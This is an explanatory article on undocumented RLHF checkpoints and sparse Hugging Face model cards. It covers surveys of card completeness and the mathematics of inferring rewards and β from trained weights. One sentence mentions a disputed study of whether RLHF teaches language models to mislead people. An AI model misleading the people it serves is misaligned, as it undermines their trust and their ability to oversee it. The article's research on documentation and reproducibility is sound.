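# Undocumented RLHF checkpoints and what incomplete model cards do to reproducibility and safety review

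## What an RLHF checkpoint is and what a model card is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can already produce fluent text. Each run leaves one or more checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine what text it produces), and developers post many of these copies on public sites. Some are finished models with pages of description. Others are tests uploaded halfway through an experiment, with an automatically generated description or none. Anyone can usually download such a test and get it to answer questions, but repeating the experiment or deding whether the model is safe to use takes information that isn't in the weights. The usual place for that information is the model card, a document that developers publish with the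 weights.

### From base model to RLHF model

RLHF training starts from a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, and their account illustrates the steps that follow. They began with three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models. Given a post to summarise, Pythia without further training kept writing well past the length of a summary.

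Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first: the model learns to imitate example answers. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 posts with summaries that people had written.

The developers next train the reward model, which requires preference pairs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. One reply recommends a hot wash straight away. The other recommends letting the wax harden, scraping it off and ironing the rest into a paper towel. A labeller reads both and picks the second. The question, the chosen reply and the rejected reply make one preference pair. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply need only be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

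The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra output that gives a single number. Training on preference pairs (92,858 of them in the Reddit experiment) pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The scores are only a stand-in for quality. In one published sample, the writer's mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer takes revenge with music that shakes the walls. The RLHF model's summary wrongly says that the mother shook the walls, but the largest reward model gave it 1.33, almost exactly the human-written summary's score. The same reward model gave −3.99 to the summary from the small SFT model that preceded the RLHF model.

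In the last step, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the SFT model's weights to raise the scores. Without a restraint, this process can drift towards odd text that scores well. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and a number called β sets its weight. Lambert explains that the larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point.

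DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a common alternative that needs no separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the stored preference pairs, making the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, again relative to a reference model. It also uses less memory than PPO, which typically has to hold three or four models at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and often a value model, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score.

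Only one of those four is the product. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public site for sharing models, and writes much of the software that people use to train them. According to *PPO Trainer*, its documentation for one such program, the upload function sends the trained model and the files that prepare text for it. The reward model is not included unless somebody uploads it separately.

Large developers have since added stages to this sequence, which gives a model's description more training history to cover. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, follows SFT and preference tuning with a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some 2026 models also combine several specialist models into one; Nemotron 3 Ultra drew on more than ten.

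### What a checkpoint contains

*Sharing pretrained models*, a Hugging Face tutorial, describes a typical repository, the folder on the Hub that holds one model. The repository contains a small configuration file for the shape of the network, a handful of files that govern how text is split into tokens, and one file of more than 400 megabytes that holds the weights. The weights are tables of numbers, with no labels showing which training examples shaped them. An SFT checkpoint and a PPO checkpoint made from the same base model normally have tables of identical size with somewhat different values, and those values don't explicitly record whose preferences the training used or how large β was.

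The Hugging Face documentation for PPO gives a short command for checking that the training program runs. The command uses the same one-billion-weight Pythia base model as the model to train, the SFT model and the reward model, which Hugging Face calls a "dummy reward model". This reward model had no training on preferences, so its scores are meaningless. The same page reports a real run from the same base model, with a proper reward model and a hundred times as many training episodes. With GPT-4o mini as judge, that checkpoint had a preferred rate of 64.7%, against 33.0% for the SFT checkpoint. Both commands produce a model trained with PPO, and someone with only the two weight files would have to try the models out to learn which was which.

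Many fine-tuned models on the Hub are adapters, which store a small set of additional weights and leave the base model unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a model as large as the base. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the addition to each large table of weights is the product of two thin ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables) stores 131,072, less than one per cent. Hobbyists like adapters because they are small, but an adapter is useless without the right base model. New users do not always realise which kind of model they have made. In a forum thread, *Using autotrain locally model is not pushed to hub*, a user asks why the main model files are missing after an upload. The answer is that the program had saved only the adapter, which the user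 could merge into the base model to get a full set of weights.

Checkpoints also differ in how far along they are, and "final" can mean either the last save of one training run or the product of the whole training sequence. An SFT model is an intermediate product of that sequence even when its own training has finished. Ai2, a research institute, publishes both intermediate and final models openly. Its *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists the base model, the SFT stage and the DPO stage separately, and includes the stage in the model's name, as in "Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT". A name like "test" or "ppo" gives much less information. The checkpoint might be the last save of a careful run or the first save of one that its owner soon abandoned.

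### Why people upload test checkpoints

One reason to upload checkpoints is backup. In *Is it possible to push to HuggingFace on every checkpoint while training*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, Farley wanted to send every save to the Hub with the training program's internal state, to download later and resume from the same point. A rented machine can disappear overnight, and a copy elsewhere is an easy safeguard. The Hub is also a simple way to pass a file of several gigabytes to a colleague, and an organisation can have a shared space there where all its members contribute.

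Some researchers, such as Huang and colleagues, always upload their trained models to the Hub. Their list has 36 checkpoints, made up of SFT, reward and PPO models in three sizes, each trained with four different random seeds, and it links to the training log for each one. They deliberately include failed runs so that others can study them.

Other uploads come from tutorials. The Hugging Face tutorial has readers create a repository named "dummy-model", and in a later exercise, they upload a model, look at the page and then delete it. If they forget to delete it, the page stays public unless they made it private.

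Hugging Face's training software can also upload checkpoints automatically. This is off by default, but a single setting turns it on, and many people start from someone else's script, which may already have it on. With the setting on, the defaults in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* are to save every 500 training steps and upload at every save. The repository is named after the output folder unless the user chooses another name. A developer can therefore publish a series of partly trained models without deciding to publish each one.

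The uploader does not need a description for any of these purposes, because the person making a backup knows what is in it and the colleague can ask.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues presented the paper in January 2019 at a conference on fairness and accountability, and fairness was much of their motive. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition products made far more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the products were in use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to state what a model was for and to report its performance separately for different groups of people.

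The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It focuses on evaluation and use. Training algorithms and parameters take up one line under model details, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". They intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. An experiment in progress has had no such review, so a test checkpoint fits the format awkwardly. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty and care of the people who write it, so they counted it as one tool among several, alongside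 outside audits and adversarial testing.

On the Hub, the card is a file named README.md, which the site displays as the model's front page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it consists of a header followed by free text for human readers. The header is written in YAML, a plain format of field names and values, and the site uses it to sort models and link them to one another. Its fields include language, licence, tags and training datasets. For a fine-tuned model, the most important field is `base_model`, which holds the Hub name of the model the developer started from, or several names if the developer merged models. The site uses this field to infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy (one with less precise numbers to save space), and the uploader can correct the inference.

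Hugging Face asks for more detail about training than Mitchell and colleagues did. Its *Building a model card* tells developers to record whatever would help someone reproduce the model, such as how they prepared the data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the learning rate. That advice suits ordinary fine-tuning, but RLHF also involves a reward model, a reference model and β. The Hugging Face guide to the card's header describes no field for any of these, so developers have to remember to add them in the free text.

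Very little of this is required. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, part of a 2022 guidebook that Mitchell co-wrote, marks both the base model and the training procedure as optional. Under the template, a full card needs three kinds of contributor: a developer, someone who understands the technology's effects on society, and a project organiser. For a test upload, one person would have to fill all three roles. Hugging Face also states that "Model cards are not a requirement when publishing models," and a repository that a user creates with the company's Python library starts with one hidden file and no README. The library's training program can write a card automatically at the end of a run, using the settings available to it.

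### Running, repeating and judging a model

People download checkpoints for different purposes, and a model card that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

To run a model, you need its weights, its configuration and tokenizer files and, if it is an adapter, the base model. A note on the expected input format also helps. For example, the summarising models of Huang and colleagues need the post in a fixed layout that ends in "TL;DR:" with no space after it, because a trailing space can disrupt the output.

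Repeating the experiment means running the training again and getting a model that behaves in much the same way. The list of what this requires is far longer: the base model, the example answers, the preference pairs, the reward model if there was one, the reference model, β and the other settings, the software and the random seed. Much of this list concerns data, which has its own document in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is. The framework's model card covers evaluation, risks and intended uses. Its data card covers how the developers prepared the dataset, and the framework links this card to reproducibility.

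A safety reviewer judges what the model will do when people use it, including people who ask it for something harmful. To do this, the reviewer wants test results, the intended use, known faults and some idea of what the reward encouraged.

A developer can meet either of the last two needs without meeting the other. Mitchell and colleagues' example card for a toxic-comment detector lists the training data as proprietary, which rules out repeating the work, but a reviewer can still use its results on comments that mention different social groups. Hugging Face prints the test command with the dummy reward model in full, so anyone with the hardware can run it again, but the settings give a reviewer no evidence about how the resulting model would treat a harmful request.

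An undocumented checkpoint serves only the first aim. A reviewer can still ask the model questions, but has to choose them without knowing what the training rewarded.

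## What the cards say, what they omit and how common the gap is

### Five examples

TRL, the Hugging Face library that includes the PPO program described earlier, generates model cards automatically by filling in a short template. A good example is *Model Card for ppo_tldr*, which covers a PPO demonstration model by sergiopaniego, a Hugging Face staff member.

The card opens with "This model is a fine-tuned version of None." None is Python's empty value, and it appears where the base model's name should be, evidently because the program filling in the card had no name to insert. The licence field similarly contains only the word "license".

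The card then gives sample code that asks the model whether to visit the past or the future in a time machine. This is probably stock text. The "tldr" in the model's name suggests that it summarises Reddit posts, and a model trained for that task takes posts in a fixed layout as input, so a new user would learn little from its answer to the sample question.

The training section names PPO, cites a 2019 paper on the method and links to a log on Weights & Biases, a site where developers record training runs. It also lists the versions of five software libraries. Four are ordinary releases, but the version of TRL is "0.28.0.dev0", which means the owner used code from between two releases. Such code can change daily while the version number stays the same.

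A researcher who wants to repeat the run therefore learns the algorithm and most of the software from the card, but not the base model, the data, the reward model, β or the random seed. The log may contain several of these, since such logs usually record a run's settings, but it is useful only while the owner keeps it public. The card also omits the training step, but the page shows it in the upload message, "Training in progress, step 500". This is probably the run's first save, since 500 steps is the default interval between saves. The message doesn't show how much longer training continued.

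The card for ignacioct's *my_ppo_model* uses an earlier version of TRL's text. It describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to steer its output "according to a value, function, or human feedback". That wording would fit almost any reward, from thousands of human judgements to a rule that rewards short answers. In the sample code, the program inserted the path of a temporary folder instead of the model's address on the Hub, so the code won't run on another computer until the user corrects it. The card lists no library versions, but it explains how to load the model with its value head, which serves as the value model in PPO.

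The Transformers library, which TRL builds on, can also generate a card, which is the full Hugging Face template with nothing filled in. On the page of one SFT model, the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" appears 39 times, beside headings such as the developer, the licence, the base model, the training data and the results. The template's one complete sentence of advice recommends making users aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations, but it doesn't list any. The only facts about this model are two tags in the header, "trl" and "sft", for the training library and the method.

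Some repositories have no card. The Hub page for Abeee's *RLHF* shows "No model card" and six downloads in the past month. The only clue to the model's training is the repository's name. The page is still quite long because the Hub automatically adds instructions for running the model in several popular programs, but these would look much the same for a summariser, a chatbot or a failed experiment.

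The fifth card is two sentences long, and a person wrote it. It is the best of the five for someone interested in the RLHF training. The first sentence describes the checkpoint as a test model for RLHF. The second names the reward model and lists its training data as 1,000 examples from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs. That is about a hundredth of what Huang and colleagues used, so the reward model is probably rough, and a checkpoint trained against it may have picked up its mistakes.

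The handwritten card still does not specify which 1,000 examples the owner used. It names the reward model but not the account that holds it, so more than one repository could match. The card also has no header, which the site flags with a warning on the page.

The table compares the five pages on the points that matter most for repeating or judging an RLHF run. "Blank" means a template heading with a placeholder under it, and a dash means the page has nothing on the point.

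| | TRL demonstration | Older TRL text | Blank template | No card | Handwritten card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | PPO | Reinforcement learning, with a PPO tag | SFT tag | "RLHF" in the name | RLHF |
| Software versions | Five libraries | – | Blank | – | – |
| Base model | "None" | – | Blank | – | – |
| Data and version | – | – | Blank | – | 1,000 examples of hh-rlhf for the reward model, no version |
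| Reward | – | "a value, function, or human feedback" | – | – | Name of the reward model |
| β | – | – | – | – | – |
| Training step | 500, in the upload message | – | – | – | – |
| Seed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Purpose | – | Text generation | Blank | – | Testing RLHF |
| Evaluation | – | – | Blank | – | – |
| Known faults | – | – | Blank | – | – |

None of the cards in the table includes β or the seed. Even a conscientious owner could easily leave them out, because under training settings the template has a prompt only for the run's numerical precision.

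### Cards across the whole Hub

Five pages are too few to show how common these gaps are, but several research groups have counted cards on a large scale. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata and cards of 1.86 million models, the whole public Hub at the time. They found a card for 67.04% of the models, so about a third, like Abeee's, had none.

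The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. Length is a poor guide to content, because the blank template has roughly 300 words even without the hidden instructions to the developer, so a card with no information about its model can be longer than the median.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the cards of fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from, using the base model named in each model's metadata to build family trees. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrases appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantised copies, so Laufer and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning software added them.

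An RLHF checkpoint is always trained from a parent model, so the tendency of derived models to have shorter cards matters here. A shorter card is not always a loss, since a reader can look up the network's design and the original training data on the parent's card. But the reward model, the preference data and β belong to the checkpoint's own training, and the parent's developer could not have known them.

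The 30% figure is only a rough estimate of how many cards are generated automatically. The search probably misses many of them, since neither phrase appears in the visible text of the two program-written TRL cards above. It can also include cards that a developer improved by hand without deleting the original notice.

The comparison between parents and children also leaves out many of the children with the worst documentation, so the real drop from parent to child is probably larger. Laufer and colleagues report that nearly all models with family ties have a card, and that missing cards are far more common among models with no relatives. Part of this difference must arise because the Hub relies on the card's header for the parent's name, so a fine-tuned model without a card usually has no declared parent and isn't counted in its family.

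Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, examined the header entries for 760,460 models, using data from July 2024. Only 15.4% of the models declared a base model, 9.9% a dataset and 37.8% a licence. Some developers trained their models from scratch and had no base model to declare, but nearly every model was trained on a dataset, so few developers had a similar reason to omit that entry.

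These percentages exclude information that appears only in a card's text. The handwritten card above would count as declaring no dataset, even though the dataset's name is in its second sentence. For licences, Stalnaker and colleagues estimated the size of this error by checking the 100 most downloaded models that had no licence tag. They found a licence for 16, most often by following a link to GitHub. The machine-readable figures therefore miss some documentation, but the manual search found no licence for the other 84 models.

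Header entries can also be wrong. Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models that listed themselves as their own base model, 1,416 cases where the dataset field named a model, and 2,501 base-model entries that matched nothing they could find on the Hub. A survey that only checks whether a field is filled in counts all of these as documentation.

### Popular models and everything else

Popular models are much more likely to have a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 (99.6%) of the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. This is compatible with Laufer and colleagues' overall rate of 67%, because 500 models are about 0.02% of the 2.67 million on the Hub in early 2026 and hardly affect the overall rate.

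Chae and colleagues then searched the cards for safety information, using words from a list of risk categories by NIST, the American standards agency. By this method, 376 of the 500 models (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Information security was the most common topic (288 models), and harmful bias was third (183). A word search doesn't distinguish test results from warnings. It could also count the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", which is in the blank template, even when nothing is written under it.

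Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content. Developers often left out how they tested the model, what failures they saw and what kinds of prompt caused them. They also rarely disclosed whether another AI system had supplied training data or preference judgements, so a user can't tell whose standards a model's refusals reflect. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to fill these gaps.

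Within the top 500 models, the study found no meaningful link between downloads and the depth of documentation. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related words. The developer mattered more. For example, cards for Meta and Google models had more safety terms than cards for Qwen models.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning From the Best* that popular models had fuller cards. They compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, using a snapshot from 28 February 2026. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub.

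The two results don't contradict each other, because Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with one another and counted words about governance, whereas Wu and colleagues compared a much wider range of models and counted all words. The difference in card length that Wu and colleagues found was also modest. Its Cliff's delta was 0.296, which means that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one roughly 65% of the time. The comparison also doesn't prove that longer cards attract users, since a well-known laboratory may have more time for documentation and get downloads because of its name.

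Even the unpopular models in this study were better known than most test uploads. Wu and colleagues left out models with fewer than two likes, which alone cut their sample from 967,002 to 66,909. They also left out repositories smaller than about 300 megabytes, which would exclude many LoRA adapters.

A similar pattern exists for datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues of 7,433 dataset cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. These figures are for datasets rather than models, but they suggest that a survey that starts with popular uploads can greatly understate how often documentation is missing.

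The largest recent study of what cards contain also has a popularity threshold, though a lower one. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.94 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, or about 3%. They ran a program that gathers each model's documentation into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. Datasets appeared in 39.35% of these lists, hyperparameters (the settings of a model or its training) in 25.40%, technical limitations in 16.74% and a safety risk assessment in 9.76%.

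The datasets figure is four times the 9.9% that Stalnaker and colleagues found. The two groups worked two years apart and used different tools, but much of the difference must come from which models they selected, because Stalnaker and colleagues included hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone had downloaded.

Erfan and colleagues report separate results for a group that is closer to the ordinary RLHF upload, the 48,623 text-generation models in their sample with neither a linked paper nor a declared dataset. Just 6.66% of these had an entry for limitations and 4.81% had one for safety risks. Among the 4,653 text-generation models with both a paper and a dataset, the figures were 61.59% and 26.39%. A team that writes a paper has usually already described its training and tests, so it has less left to write for the card.

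Some of the study's other figures need more caution. The program found a meaningful description for only 211 models (0.22%) and a statement of intended use for none. The zero probably reflects the program more than the cards, because intended use has been a standard section since Mitchell and colleagues' proposal and large developers commonly fill it in. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect which fields show up. The 0.22% may have the same problem.

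The evaluation results in a model card may be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) tested 500 models for sentiment analysis, which means classifying text as positive or negative, using nearly 80,000 judgements by annotators. About 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and about 88% of the developers had overstated their model's performance in the card. It is unclear whether developers of RLHF models exaggerate as often. Their results are harder to check because most requests that people send to a chatbot have no single correct answer.

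Documentation of training data may be getting worse among the models that people use most. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of downloads up to August 2025, models that disclosed their training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. These figures are shares of downloads, not of models on the Hub, so a few very popular releases can change them substantially.

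Stalnaker and colleagues cite surveys of 55,280 and 63,182 models, from 2023 and 2024, that had already found most models on the Hub had no documentation. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues studied 159,132 models in the same period for *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* and found little information about data or bias. They have since extended that work in a longitudinal study, *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (2026). By 2025, two thirds of models had a card of some kind. Automatic cards may account for part of the increase, but the surveys are not strictly comparable because they used different methods.

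### The rate for RLHF and test checkpoints

None of these surveys reports separately on RLHF checkpoints or test uploads, so the share of these with an inadequate card or no card is unknown.

Model names provide the closest available count of test uploads. Stalnaker and colleagues found 3,900 models named just "test", the third most common name on the Hub. They did not report how many of these had documentation, and a model with that name could be any kind of model. Many test uploads also have other names, as the examples above show.

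Searching for the names of training methods wouldn't solve the problem. The most common model name was "ppo-LunarLander-v2", with 5,660 copies. These models were trained with PPO to land a simulated spacecraft, a popular beginners' exercise in reinforcement learning that involves no human feedback or language model.

A better survey might start from tags such as "trl", "ppo" and "dpo", which TRL adds to the headers of its automatic cards. It would still miss repositories whose cards have no header, like the handwritten one above, and most repositories whose owners uploaded only the weights. Researchers would have to find those by inspecting repository files or running the models.

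Test checkpoints are derived from other models, have few downloads and rarely accompany a paper. In the general surveys, all three characteristics are associated with thinner documentation. But anyone who trains with TRL may get a card automatically, so RLHF checkpoints could be more likely than the average model to have a card but less likely to have a useful one.

### Why developers leave cards sparse

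*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 13 developers of generative models about their documentation. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on the Hub and 95 who use such models in their software. Neither sample is likely to contain many people who upload a model as a test and never look at its card. Tang and colleagues recruited only developers with experience of documenting models, all in the United States or the European Union. Ajibode and colleagues received 50 replies to the 697 invitations they sent to publishers.

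Only 22% of publishers in the survey reported full documentation for more than four fifths of their models. Lack of time was the most common reason. About two thirds said that deadlines always or often kept them from completing a card, and about 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording every detail. Hugging Face's guidance may add to the burden. A developer who fine-tunes image models for fashion told Tang and colleagues in an interview that learning to write a card meant reading a very long page, and that the effort was "just a little too much".

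Some developers also doubted that anyone would read their cards. A developer of story-writing models told Tang and colleagues that users preferred to ask questions on Discord, a chat service. Two others had put considerable work into sections on bias and ethics but received no useful response. People who do read a card may want different things from it than its writer expected. In the survey, 31.6% of users counted incomplete documentation among their three main worries about reusing a model, compared with 18% of publishers.

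Legal and commercial worries can lead developers to withhold information. The story-writing developer had used copyrighted material and feared legal trouble over distributing it. Developers in this position might give the size of a dataset but not its contents. The fashion developer worried that a competitor could use a published dataset to build a similar product. Another interviewee asked why anyone would want to advertise a model's weaknesses. These motives seem less important among publishers generally, since only about 13% in the survey said competition often or always discouraged them from sharing information. Few people who upload an intermediate checkpoint from a PPO run are likely to be protecting a product.

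Other information is missing because the developer never produced it. The story-writing developer knew of no good benchmark for storytelling and saw no point in reporting scores on mathematics questions, so he compared outputs from the same prompts by eye and left standard results off the card. A researcher on a large language model said that the people who build models often lack the training to test them for harmful behaviour. In his project, a separate ethics team ran those tests and wrote that section of the card. A person working alone on an RLHF experiment has no such team and may have only the reward score to report under "Evaluation".

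Many developers are also unsure whose job some of this is. One interviewee saw no need to report bias that came from a public dataset, because he assumed other people were already studying it. The story-writing developer preferred a licence that released him from responsibility for what users did with his model. Another pasted the same disclaimer into every card his team produced. For an RLHF checkpoint, leaving this work to others fails because the base model's developer can't report biases that a later reward introduced, and someone who downloads the checkpoint may not know what that reward was.

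Sometimes the developer has written the information down, but users look for it somewhere else. Ajibode and colleagues found that 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README file, while 42% of users expected them in a configuration file. For evaluation results, most publishers again chose the README, but the largest group of users expected the model card. On the Hub, the README and the model card are the same file, so part of that disagreement may be about names.

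The survey question most relevant to test checkpoints was whether publishers left a card incomplete because documentation felt unnecessary for that model. About 15% said this was always or often a reason, and another 41% said it sometimes was. Ajibode and colleagues do not report which models the publishers had in mind, but a backup or a trial run would be an obvious candidate.

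## Repeating an RLHF run from a published checkpoint

How much a missing setting matters depends on what someone means by repeating a result. In Hugging Face's PPO demonstration, for example, training roughly doubled how often a summariser's outputs were preferred. One researcher might download the checkpoint and run the same comparison again. Another might train a new model with the same data and settings to see whether the recipe works again. A third might use a different base model and different preference pairs to see whether PPO improves summaries in general.

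| Task | What it requires | What a checkpoint supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the evaluation | Test questions, input format, sampling settings, scoring code or judge, number of runs | The weights and tokenizer files |
| Re-training with the same recipe | Starting model, reference model, reward model or preference pairs, prompts, β and other settings, software versions, number of seeds | A finished model to compare with the new one |
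| Testing the claim with a new recipe | An exact statement of the claim and of how the developers measured it | One example of the effect |

A checkpoint helps most with the first task, because the researcher is testing the weights themselves. Re-training requires the inputs to the run, most of which are missing from the five pages described earlier. Conferences ask authors for much the same items in their checklists. *VeriEvol* (2026), a project on mathematical questions that involve images, provides a full release, including the training data and a settings file that fixes the software version, optimiser, batch size, KL coefficient (another name for β), length limit and seed.

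A new recipe requires the least information about the old run, but a failure is hard to interpret because the claim may be wrong or the new recipe may differ in something important. The preference data alone can make a large difference. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post from 2024, describes experiments with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. DPO added 1.3 points to the model's benchmark score with Anthropic's hh-rlhf data and 2.9 points with UltraFeedback, a cleaner dataset. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points.

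### The RLHF objective

RLHF training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is an average over the trained model's answers. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the exact optimum, which earlier researchers had already derived:

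trained probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward ÷ β), which makes higher-reward answers more likely relative to lower-reward ones. A smaller β strengthens this effect. The formula then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

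Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. The reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(2), about 7.39, and exp(0), which is 1, so the first answer's new probability is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. Raising it to 1 would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A model that always gave the first answer would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, which is 0.65, compared with 0.72 at a probability of 0.88.

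If the rewards are instead 2 and 0 and β is 1, the multipliers are again exp(2) and exp(0), and the first answer again has a probability of 0.88. The two runs use different rewards and penalties but produce the same model. Rewards of 11 and 10 with β at 0.5 would also produce it, because adding the same amount to both rewards multiplies both products by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by Z.

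### Working backwards from the weights

Rearranging the formula gives the reward that would explain a trained model:

reward = β × log(trained probability ÷ reference probability) + β × log Z

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt compare. In the example, the two logarithms are 0.57 and −1.43, a gap of 2. The rewards differed by 1 if β was 0.5, and by 2 if β was 1. Someone with both models can calculate the gap but can't tell from the weights which β was used. This matters when readers suspect that a result came from too weak a penalty, as they might with a disputed study of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The paper on that study did not include its training settings.

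*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a developer could raise or lower all the rewards for any one prompt by the same amount without changing the optimal model. Because of this prompt-only term, researchers can't tell from the weights which prompts had low average rewards and so might have been difficult.

The level and scale of a reward model's scores are arbitrary. Huang and colleagues trained four reward models with 2.8 billion weights, changing only the seed. All four agreed with human choices about 67% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but their average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4. The researchers removed the difference in level by shifting each model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but differences in scale remained. The 6.9-billion-weight models' scores were about 40% more spread out than the 2.8-billion-weight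 models', so the same β of 0.05 was a weaker restraint relative to the reward.

The implied reward is still useful. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the log ratio between a small model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning as a reward for training other models. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 48.3% to 58.3% without the original reward. But they note that neither the scale of the original reward nor β can be recovered from the two checkpoints, so they had to adjust their own penalty during training to suit the scale they found.

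Unlike the original reward model, an implied reward also requires the right reference model. If the developer started PPO from an SFT model and never uploaded it, a researcher might use the base model instead, and the result would mix the effect of the reward with everything the model learned during SFT. The implied reward also includes any other bonus or penalty used in training, such as a deduction for unfinished answers.

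The ratio is also awkward for text that one of the models almost never writes, because a tiny probability can produce a huge logarithm. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists several measures, and a researcher has to choose among them. Some of them cap very small probabilities or give more weight to likely words.

Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models on the same preference pairs, in the same order. The DPO models' implied rewards were less accurate than the reward models on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four seeds, even though DPO should be the best case for an implied reward because it fits one directly to the preference pairs. One cause they suspected is that a reward model can easily change its single output number, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to have the same effect. *Why is Your Language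 Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses this kind of training mathematically.

Even a perfect copy of the reward model would not show what the developers wanted. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, PPO made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5, the judge, tended to choose longer summaries. Someone with the weights could find that longer summaries had become more likely. But the scores would look the same whether the developers wanted more complete summaries or the reward model simply rewarded length.

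All of this assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose the run with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.5 stops when the first answer's probability is 0.70. The log ratios differ by 0.85, so someone who knew the correct β would calculate a reward gap of 0.42, less than half the true one. The same probabilities would be optimal for a finished run with a β of 1.18. An early checkpoint from a run with a strong reward can therefore look the same as the final checkpoint from a run with a weak reward. This is a problem when the only clue about a checkpoint is an upload message such as "Training in progress, step 500".

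### The 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summariser

Huang and colleagues had much more than a checkpoint to work with, because OpenAI had released the code, the preference data and a 1.3-billion-parameter model from its 2020 experiment. They still needed 25 numbered notes to describe what they had to get right, and some of these were informed guesses.

OpenAI's paper reported a million training episodes, each a prompt with an answer, but the training set was much smaller, so Huang and colleagues inferred that the program had gone through the posts more than eight times. They also noticed that OpenAI's model always wrote fewer than 48 tokens and always ended its summaries properly, and they worked out from the code how the training had probably achieved this. When the paper and the code gave different formulas for the reward model's starting weights, they took the paper's version to be a typo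 and followed the code.

Several of the notes are about where a summary ends. A language model marks the end of its text with a special token, and many training programs use the same token to pad short examples to a common length. Because these programs ignore padding, they also ignore the real end marker, and the trained model often doesn't stop writing. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

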